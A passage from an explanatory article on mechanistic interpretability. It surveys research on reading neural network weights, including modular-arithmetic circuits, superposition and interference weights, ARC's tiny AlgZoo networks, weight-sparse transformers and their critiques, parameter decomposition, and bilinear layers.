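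Finally, they removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five made the error much larger, but removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. This is the most persuasive of the four pieces of evidence, because waves could fit the weights well without producing the answers. The account is still approximate, since 79 hidden units fit the pattern less closely, and it took a great deal of manual work for one simple task.

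Even here, no single weight is enough to identify the algorithm. A weight for the number 57 in the first table is the sum of several waves' heights at that point, and it looks arbitrary without the weights for the other 112 numbers beside it.

Other networks have learned similar solutions. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a simpler network whose weights follow from a formula, although the trained weights contain some noise. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric structure in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

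However, knowing the task is not enough to know the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues (2023) showed that changing the training settings can lead to different kinds of mechanism for modular addition, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts. For example, a network could start from the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, at 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420° again. This method needs no products of sines and cosines in its first step, but its signal weakens when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other.

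This finding is evidence against the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption in some tests of faithfulness. The finding also shows that weights can reveal differences that black-box access cannot, since two networks that always give the right answer look identical from outside. But how different their reasoning is depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the various circuits share a single, more abstract algorithm.

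### Units with several meanings

These successes depended on finding out what the units at each end of a weight respond to. Some units make this difficult. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle property, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues generated images that activate the unit strongly. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the unit appears to detect separate things.

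Suppose a unit that responds to both cats and cars has a weight of 0.3 into a later unit that detects pets. The weight may help with cats, but it also makes every car look slightly more like a pet, and other weights have to compensate. If both units had five meanings, this one weight would stand for 25 connections between meanings, and nobody could adjust or interpret any of them separately.

The mixture does not necessarily arise because the network cannot tell the concepts apart. One layer of InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars, by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this signal over several units that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, later layers can still separate them, and the network has saved a unit for something else. This is superposition, because the features for cars and dogs share units. (A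 feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car.)

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition also creates connections between features that have nothing to do with each other. The smallest example uses a type of network from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which squeezes its inputs into a few hidden units and then tries to restore them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, restate its formula:

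output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is the table of weights into the hidden units, and Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The hidden units have no activation function.

Let the inputs be three rare and unrelated entries in a health record (asthma, a broken wrist and gout), each 1 if present and 0 if not. With only two hidden units, each entry's two weights are the coordinates of an arrow in a plane. The network can keep the three arrows as far apart as possible by placing them at 120° to each other:

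| Entry | Weight into hidden unit 1 | Weight into hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1 | 0 |
| Broken wrist | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Gout | −0.5 | −0.87 |

For a patient with only asthma, the hidden units output 1 and 0. To restore each entry, the network multiplies these outputs by that entry's weights and adds the products. This gives 1 for asthma, −0.5 for a broken wrist and −0.5 for gout. A patient with only a broken wrist or only gout likewise gets 1 for that condition and −0.5 for the other two, because the effective weight between any two entries is the cosine of 120°, which is −0.5.

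ReLU turns both −0.5s into 0, so the output copies the record perfectly. The method fails when entries occur together. If the patient has asthma and a broken wrist, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the network restores both entries at half strength. If the patient has all three, every sum is 0 and the record disappears. But patients with more than one entry are rare, so the network makes fewer errors overall than if it had stored two entries perfectly and dropped the third.

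The bias is needed for five arrows, though not for three. Olah, Turner and Conerly find that some of these networks arrange features as a pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. The effective weight between neighbours is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, which is positive, so ReLU does not remove it. A bias of −0.31 cancels it, but also reduces the real signal from 1 to 0.69. Larger weights can restore a full-strength signal to 1.

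In the records, asthma is not evidence against a broken wrist, but someone who read the effective weights in the three-entry network would conclude that it is. The effective weights of −0.5 all come from fitting three arrows into a plane. The weights in the table are even less informative, because rotating all the arrows by 90° changes asthma's weight into the first hidden unit from 1 to 0 without changing any output.

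The effective weights do not change under that rotation, so by the previous section's test they are facts about the function. They are also faithful, since asthma does weaken the signal for a broken wrist when a patient has both, but a reader can't learn anything about asthma or wrists from them.

### Real and accidental connections

Olah, Turner and Conerly, who work on interpretability at Anthropic, call such accidental connections interference weights. They consider two definitions. Under the first, interference is the difference between the network's effective weights and those of an ideal network with enough units for every feature. Under the second, a connection is interference if deleting it alone does not increase the network's error.

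Filtering out interference weights would be easy if they were always small. In a copying network with 100 features and 20 hidden units, the real connections, from each feature to itself, mostly stand out. Retraining also helps identify them. In a second network trained from another random seed, the real weights were again clearly positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first.

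They then gave a network a harder task, in which each output depended on several inputs. With 128 features in 16 dimensions, many real connections were no larger than the accidental ones. They had seen the same overlap in a language model feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text. Ignoring small weights would therefore remove some real connections and keep some accidental ones.

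Deleting connections one by one takes too much computation in large models, because ten million features have 100 trillion possible pairs. Olah, Turner and Conerly already train models with tens of millions of features. They describe their note as very preliminary, and its experiments use only toy networks.

In a follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They calculated its effective weights, about 331 million of them, between tokens, positions, features and the scores for the next token. They then estimated these weights' effectiveness (how much a weight changes the model's predictions) and helpfulness (how much the error would rise without it).

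In one example, the model has to predict the "E" that follows "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Other parts of the model usually override it. "E" is the top prediction because all three main paths through the model give it a fairly high score, although none of them ranks it first.

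Some large weights are as helpful as they seem. For example, a feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on the Chinese full stop and on pieces of Chinese characters. But readers cannot tell from a weight's size alone whether it is like these or like the one from "IN" to "utions".

A third feature, which responds to line breaks in blocks of computer code, shows that reading one path without the others gives the wrong answer, as with the connection-weight scores. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but a second path, through the model's attention layer, carries almost the opposite signal. The two add up to a roughly constant amount, so the feature does not measure how far along the text is. The direct weight from the line-break token is small, while other kinds of white space have strongly negative weights. The attention layer supplies the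 information that the text is the right kind of code, and the negative weights keep the feature from responding to spaces.

Removing the 70% of weights with the least effectiveness raised the model's error by only 0.01, so its typical probability for the correct next token fell by about 1%. That still leaves about 100 million weights to interpret. Based on an estimate from a sample, a more selective filter might keep 90% of the total helpfulness with about 8 million weights, which is still almost three times the number of parameters in the original model.

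Whether an explanation should include interference weights depends on its purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly think researchers who want to know what a model has learned to do can probably ignore these weights, though they are not certain. They also mention the hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network. An auditor looking for failures would therefore need to include the interference weights. A patient with both asthma and a broken wrist would also need them in an explanation, because the accidental connection is part of the true reason for that patient's result.

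### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The tiny language model has millions of parameters, but much smaller networks might be readable. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The networks ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

ARC sets an unusually definite standard for an explanation, which must yield an estimate of how often the network is right, derived from the network's structure rather than from trying it on examples. One test compares the estimate's error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. A stricter test counts the bits of surprise the explanation leaves, where one bit is the surprise of learning a fact that was equally likely to go either way. ARC considers a network fully understood when the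 explanation leaves no more bits of surprise than training used to select the network.

| Numbers in the list | Hidden units | Parameters | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | explained |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less explained |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | only partly described |

For the smallest network, ARC first rescaled the hidden units so that the weights from the input became 1 and −1, which does not change the function. It then used the exact-formula method to divide the possible inputs into six regions and work out the linear formula for each. In four of the regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients would have to be exactly equal to guarantee it, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,000. From this mismatch, ARC calculated that the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 lists, which is very close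 to the measured rate.

The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the four regions, and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC thinks this plausibly matches what training had to get right. ARC also wrote by hand a version of the network that is always correct and whose weights are all 1 or −1. After this version has processed both numbers, its hidden units output ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 − x2), as do those of the thermometer network.

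The 32-parameter network already has too many regions for a satisfying case-by-case explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries among its weights to reduce the work. In the 432-parameter network, some weights are still readable. Two of its hidden units, numbers 2 and 4, approximately follow these rules at each step:

new h2 = ReLU(h2 + h4)

new h4 = ReLU(input − h2 − h4)

If the list starts with 3, 5 and 2, the two units go from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). Their sum is the largest number so far, if that number is positive, and h4 is the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum. Three more units use these two to compute what the maximum would be without one of the recent numbers.

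Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, and ARC could not describe them in this way. It built a 99% accurate network by hand on the same principle, but that network has 22 hidden units, and ARC has not managed to match most of the trained network's units to them. The errors in the approximate rules also add up. ARC says it would be a major research breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by random sampling.

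The suicide-risk network, with 751 weights and biases, is larger than the AlgZoo network. It is not necessarily harder to explain, because the AlgZoo network applies the same weights ten times in a row, which makes it deeper. A clinician also needs much less from an explanation than ARC demands. Knowing that two units track the largest number so far is useful even if nobody can calculate the network's accuracy from it. But the result makes it hard to argue that a network is readable because it has only a few hundred parameters.

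The same question of what counts as success came up in an earlier puzzle, in which Stephen Casper challenged researchers to recover the secret rule he had used to label a transformer's training data. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, he marked the challenge as solved, but with an asterisk, because the winners had not found the rule. They had made a strong case that recovering it from that network was not tractable.

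### Whether to read activations or weights

Some researchers conclude from these difficulties that meaning belongs primarily to activations, the outputs of hidden units for a particular input. In *Zoom In*, the basic units of a network are features, which correspond to single hidden units or combinations of them, and weights become meaningful once we know which features they connect. Anthropic's researchers went further with attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to one output. Olah, Turner and Conerly say the researchers chose this approach mainly to avoid interference weights. If two features are never active together, the connection between them does not appear in the graph for any real input.

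However, such a graph explains only one output. Like the exact formula for one patient, it does not show what the network would do in a different case. Turner, Wu and Batson therefore still consider it natural to base a global explanation on weights, which are the same for every input. They think the problem is the units they measured the weights between, and that a better choice of units, or basis, might make most of the weights unnecessary.

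A better basis can make weights simpler. In a network that does modular addition, the first table of weights looks like noise when listed by number, but almost all of its entries are close to zero when listed by frequency. Turner, Wu and Batson suggest that sorting tokens by language or part of speech might simplify a language model's weights in a similar way. They have not found such a basis, even for their one-layer model, and one may not exist.

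Another proposal, which the next section examines, is to split the weights themselves into pieces that add up to the original. Olah, Turner and Conerly doubt that the pieces serving different features always add up to the whole weight. Suppose a network must double two features that are never active together, and it stores one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers on the same line. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own piece of the weight, the two pieces would each be 2 and add up to 4, but the actual weight is 2. One could count the shared weight as a single piece, but they find that less natural when features share only some of their weights.

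The successful cases used both activations and weights as evidence. Researchers identified the curve detectors by their responses before reading the weights, and Nanda and colleagues found the same waves in the weights and the activations. In AlgZoo's 432-parameter network, readers who took up the challenge soon found simple formulas that closely fit the outputs of several hidden units, but they found them through observation rather than by deriving them from the weights.

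Better features alone will not remove the problem. The weight from "IN" to "utions" connects two tokens, which already have plain meanings, so it cannot result from an error in identifying features. A user who knew exactly what the weight connects would still need to test it on text to find out that the model works better without it.

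## Training and decomposing networks so that their weights can be read

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent accidental connections in a network, so researchers have to separate them from the useful ones afterwards. Two newer strategies are meant to make this easier. One is to train the network with nearly all of its weights at zero, which leaves few connections to explain. The other is to split a trained network's weights into pieces that should each do one job.

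### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each table of weights to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the share to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

Deleting small weights from a finished network is risky, as the rescaled thermometer network showed. Here the network keeps training after each deletion, so it can adapt. Zeros also make individual weights less arbitrary. When three health-record entries shared two hidden units, rotating all the arrows changed the weights but not the outputs. Most rotations turn zeros into other numbers, so requiring the zeros to stay rules out those rotations, although the units can still be reordered.

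Gao and colleagues looked for the part of a model that does a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code, and gave every node in the model an on/off switch. A node is a hidden unit, a channel in an attention layer, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the signals that pass between layers. Switching a node off freezes its output at its average over the training text. For each task, an optimization procedure looks for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the error at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them are the circuit.

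A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is frozen. It is necessary if the model fails when only the circuit is frozen. The circuits passed both tests. The sufficiency result is less impressive because the procedure had searched for circuits that pass that test. The necessity result is more independent of the search, but a node can be necessary without doing what the researchers think it does.

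### How a model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit for choosing the right mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. Two hidden units in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that there is one. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single mark.
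2. An attention head, a part of the model that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first unit to decide where to look and the second to decide what to copy. It finds the opening mark and brings its type forward to the end of the string.

Suppose the detector outputs a large number at the opening mark and 0 everywhere else, and the second unit outputs 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. Nearly all the attention then goes to the opening mark. The head outputs about 1 or −1, which raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

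OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains in terms a non-specialist can follow that the model remembers the type of mark and reproduces it at the end. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), a LessWrong post that summarizes the paper, adds that many of the circuits would fit on a whiteboard. But a reader needs the researchers' descriptions of the units as well as the nine weights. Interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team examined only three, which it chose because they looked simple.

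This circuit's two hidden units and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits. The main channels of one have 100 connections. Those of the other have 283, and the parts of that circuit that the description leaves out have another 1,217.

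That largest circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 given by a single bracket among 10.

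Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long nested list would make the model use one closing bracket instead of two, and it did. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list caused the opposite mistake. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models (models with few zero weights) of similar ability. The best evidence in the paper is that the explanation predicted errors in the complete model on inputs nobody had used to find the circuit.

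### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts training text about equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both.

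The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post about this choice of method, accepts the extra computation because sparse weights guarantee few interactions and no interference weights. Gao and colleagues are more cautious, and report that in the harder tasks concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. Some of the remaining connections therefore probably mix unrelated jobs.

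One option that needs less compute is to make only part of the model sparse. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models of up to 7 billion parameters. They reduced the connections that attention makes between tokens to about 0.4% without making predictions worse. However, the weights that compute these connections can remain dense.

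Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two with "bridges" that translate signals between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and translated that change into the dense model's signals, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

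### Whether the pruned circuits belong to the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on short stories. In two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. In the third, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four ways in which they did not match what the complete models were doing.

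In a nonsense task, the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name, where the model would normally predict "he" or "she". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to learn such a rule. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so a circuit for the nonsense task was only somewhat harder to find.

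Some pruned circuits also lacked an important step. One attention head attended to the name in the complete model, but in the pruned circuit it spread its attention evenly over all the words. It still worked because the only signals left for it to copy were strong on names and weak elsewhere. Pruning also changed the meaning of other nodes, including one that responded positively to male names in the complete model but negatively to female names in the pruned circuit.

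The last mismatch is the most serious for anyone who wants to predict a model's behaviour, because a pruned circuit can follow a different rule from the complete model. The task was to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The right rule uses the gender of the first name. But Drori pruned with sentences in which the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. That rule fails when both names have the same gender, giving "her" for Leo and Peter. The complete model was right about 81% of the time on such sentences, so it could not have been using the wrong rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that were nearly always wrong on them.

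As with the broken thermometer alarm, two mechanisms agree on the test data, and nothing in the procedure favors the one in the model. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* showed with random weights that choosing what to remove from a network can itself create a function. In the discussion under the post, one reader objected that finding something useful among random parts does not make well-formed parts meaningless. That is fair, but a low error on the task is still weak evidence that the model uses the circuit.

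Drori identified one way a small circuit can perform misleadingly well. Transformers rescale their signals before making a prediction. If hundreds of nodes each push slightly towards the right word, a circuit with only a few of them can still predict it, because the rescaling amplifies their effect. Fixing the scale at its value in the complete model made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalize better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so it is not a full solution.

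Drori criticizes the pruning procedure but takes no position on sparse training itself. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their averages, and concedes that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues had already said that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Their bracket circuit holds up best against the criticism, because it let them correctly predict how the unpruned model would fail.

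### Describing one weight at a time

Studying what a single weight does in all kinds of text requires no pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask the narrower question of when a weight matters. They set one weight to zero, run the model on a body of text and record where its predictions change. They then have a language model propose up to 100 short rules for what those places have in common. For one weight, the affected places were near words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

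To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the model's error by 0.010, and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002. The rule then accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. They also restore the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should reduce the error very little if the rule is right. A rule passes if it accounts for at least 75% of the effect and the places it excludes account for at most 25%. It also cannot apply to more than half of the text, because a rule that covered all of it would pass without explaining anything.

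The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The last column counts only weights whose rules passed reliably on average over ten further pieces of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21% | 17% | 10% |
| Dense, short stories | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
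| Dense, general text | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the middle column. By the stricter count, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable description. Weights with a large effect pass more often, at a rate of about a quarter in the sparse models.

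The rules are the most readable result of any method in this section. Anyone can understand that a weight matters near verbs of speech. But the rule does not show what the weight contributes there, or whether it makes a particular word more or less likely. A sparse model also has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, so to explain one prediction, a reader would still need to know how the relevant ones work together.

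### Splitting the weights of a finished network

Sparse training doesn't help with a network that a hospital or bank already uses. Yan, Huang and colleagues also object that it takes a lot of extra computation (*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, 2026). Parameter decomposition leaves the network unchanged and looks for pieces that add up to its weights.

The first layer of the thermometer network is a small example:

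| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | −1 |
| h2 | −1 | 1 |

We can split this table into one piece that contains only the row for h1 and another that contains only the row for h2, with zeros elsewhere. At readings of 3 and 1, removing the piece for h2 changes nothing, because h2 is inactive. At readings of 1 and 3, we can remove the piece for h1 instead.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for such a split:

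- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
- For any input, we can remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, and the output stays the same.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The words "in any combination" rule out pieces that are harmless only because they cancel each other. Suppose we add two pieces to the split that put 5 and −5 on the weight from x1 to h1. The pieces still sum to the original weights, and removing both new ones at once doesn't change the output. But removing only the −5 raises the weight from 1 to 6, and at readings of 3 and 1 the output of h1 rises from 2 to 17. A test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together would not detect this, and Drori's pruned circuits had to pass only a test of that kind.

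Simplicity is harder to define. The whole table above is already simple in one sense, because it takes a single quantity, x1 − x2, and sends it to h1 with a weight of 1 and to h2 with a weight of −1. Mathematicians call such a table rank-one. If the table is kept as one piece, that piece is needed whenever the readings differ. If it is split into its two rows, each row is needed only half the time, but each input still needs just one piece. To favour the split, Bushnaq and colleagues penalise each use of a piece more heavily when many inputs need that piece. If three of six inputs have a higher first reading and three have a higher second reading, the penalty per use is log₂(1 + 6) ≈ 2.8 with one piece and log₂(1 + 3) = 2 with two.

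### From attributions to adversarial removal

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition. Their method used slopes to estimate how much each piece contributed to an output, kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring pieces, and trained these to reproduce the output on their own. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey describe three faults in this method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Every piece was as large as the whole network, so a hundred pieces took a hundred times as much memory. Researchers had to guess in advance how many pieces an input needed, and the method worked only if they guessed well. Slopes are also often poor estimates of what happens when a piece is removed. In the two-drug network, for example, both slopes are zero for a patient who takes neither drug.

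The stochastic method fixes the first problem by using only rank-one pieces. A table of 768 by 3,072 weights has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it takes only 3,840 numbers, one for each row and column. The method trains a small additional network, rather than using slopes, to estimate how necessary each piece is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each piece by a random number between that estimate and 1. Pieces with an estimate of 1 stay as they are, while those with an estimate of 0 can end up anywhere between zero and full strength. If the output changes, some estimates were too low. A penalty on high estimates keeps the additional network from giving every piece a 1.

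This method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. Christensen and Smith (2025) then applied it to GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They used two sentences about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play, and found 96 active pieces. Suppressing one or two of them made the model less likely to name the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other. But a test on two sentences gives little evidence of what the pieces do in other text.

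Random removal rarely finds the most harmful combination among thousands of pieces, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds an adversary, a procedure that adjusts the strengths of the unneeded pieces to do as much damage as possible. Training must find pieces and estimates that withstand it.

### What adversarial decomposition found

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the tables that convert tokens to and from internal signals, and allowed up to 38,912 pieces for the rest of the model. The method used about 10,000 pieces, and processing a token requires 205 of them on average.

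Many of the pieces have a describable role. One is active on the word "it", another on line breaks, and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Some jobs are spread over several attention heads. For instance, attending to the most recent tokens depends largely on one pair of pieces that spans the heads of a layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the limit on the number of pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

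The next table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of the original training that the model had completed when it performed as well as the pieces do.

| Pieces in use | Error on new text | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

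The pieces nearly add up to the model, but those that an input supposedly does not need still have some effect on the output. After 20 steps of the adversary's search, the predictions had moved moderately far from the original, and after 160 steps they were unrelated to it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to the adversary would not necessarily be desirable, but they do not claim to have fully met their third requirement.

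An explanation can be easy to follow and still fail when tested by the adversary. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched, without the adversary, for a small set of pieces that predicts "her", and found six. Some of them carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the others respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The six pieces gave "her" a probability of about 90%, but this fell below 0.05% when the adversary was free to adjust the other pieces.

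When the search included the adversary, the number of pieces rose to 150, and the probability under attack was 44%. The two paths from the short account are still the strongest in the larger one, but the short account leaves out the pieces that suppress other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all 150. A user could therefore have an explanation that is readable but badly incomplete, or one that is nearly complete but too difficult even for the specialists who produced it. Giving the user the short one could still be honest if it came with a warning that it covers only part of the computation.

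### Decomposing only the relevant part

An auditor may care about only one kind of input. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leave the rest in one large remainder. They also train on other text so that the pieces do not have arbitrary effects there. They consider such effects a weakness of decomposing isolated sentences.

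Extracting the pieces of the same four-layer model that process CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made of only the resulting 1,638 pieces behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on other programming languages and on English.

Their most convincing test used a larger model with 12 layers and two lines of Python. Programmers conventionally import the package numpy as "np" and pandas as "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found pieces specific to each line. Each rank-one piece responds to one pattern of signals and produces another, so they swapped the output patterns of two pairs of pieces. The edited model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. The method had not trained the pieces to allow this swap. The test is an easy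 case, though, because both completions are short, memorized sequences and the model is tiny by current standards.

A programmer could understand and check such an edit without following the mathematics, but the 248 pieces from which the researchers chose the two pairs would mean little to most programmers.

### Whether the weights determine their own pieces

If the pieces are real parts of a network, repeating the decomposition should find them again. Vigouroux and Sharkey found strong agreement between two runs on the Python lines. For the full decomposition of the four-layer model, they report an average similarity of about 0.5 between the closest matches from two runs, where 1 means identical directions. This is partial agreement at best, so it is unclear which set of pieces a user should see.

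Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that such ambiguity is unavoidable if one looks only at weights. The thermometer network's table can be split by rows, split by columns or left whole, and the total is the same. If the second thermometer never reads higher, the network never uses the row for h2. We can't learn that from the table, so we need data on the signals that pass through it.

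This is right about weights alone, but the methods above already use data, since they involve running the network on examples to find which pieces are needed. The disagreement is about which data to use. Bushnaq and colleagues judge pieces mainly by the model's final output. Cao and colleagues tie each piece to one feature in the model's internal signals and train the pieces to reproduce the immediate output of the table they come from.

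In the test used to compare the two approaches, a language model read five snippets of text, four on which a given piece was active and one from another piece, and tried to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Pieces tied to features | Adversarial decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

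In the two larger models, with about 2 and 8 billion parameters, the adversarial method's pieces were no more coherent than chance. In an editing test on Qwen-3-8B, removing pieces tied to a chosen feature affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method.

These differences are large, but Cao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and on only one weight table in each model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had designed their method for a whole network. Cao and colleagues also dropped two of the four requirements, that the pieces add up to the original weights and that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, because enforcing them had mixed or negative effects. Their pieces are easier to read partly because they have to meet fewer requirements. A coherent label on a piece is useful to a user only if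 the piece is also a faithful part of the network.

### Layers that multiply

A third route changes the activation function. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention work by Pearce and colleagues from 2024 on bilinear layers as a recent example of reading circuits from weight tables. A bilinear unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, with no other activation function. One such unit is enough for the thermometer alarm:

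y = (x1 − x2)(x1 − x2) − 1 = x1² − 2x1x2 + x2² − 1

Readings of 3 and 1 give 3 in either order, and equal readings give −1, so the network again flags gaps of more than 1. Unlike the ReLU version, it has a single formula for all inputs, because no unit switches off. The formula also shows interactions between inputs. In the two-drug example, x1 × x2 is 1 only if the patient takes both drugs, so the danger appears as a coefficient on x1 × x2, which the earlier importance scores did not show.

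The coefficients of such a layer form a table of pairs, which can always be rewritten as a sum of squares with positive or negative weights. The sum is sometimes much shorter, as with the alarm's single square, (x1 − x2)². But a developer has to choose bilinear layers before training, and the list of coefficients grows quickly. With the 62 inputs of the suicide-risk network, one bilinear layer can have 1,953 pair coefficients for each output, counting squares. A second layer multiplies pairs by pairs, which gives up to 677,040 combinations of four inputs. A clinician could look up the coefficient for two drugs taken together in the first list, but would need a computer to find which combinations matter in the second.

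## Language models that read another network's weights

No clinician will read 677,040 coefficients, but a language model can read them and describe what it finds in ordinary words. If those descriptions were reliable, a hospital could give a language model a network's weights and get back an explanation that people cannot extract themselves.

Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab, a team at MIT, tried something close to this in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post about GPT-6 Astra. They use "weight-space programming" to mean having a general-purpose language model read, edit or write another network's weights directly, from a plain-language request and without gradient descent. The team published the post on 2 November 2026 and released complete logs, according to *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, a Czech news report on Root.cz.

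### Experiments with and without tools

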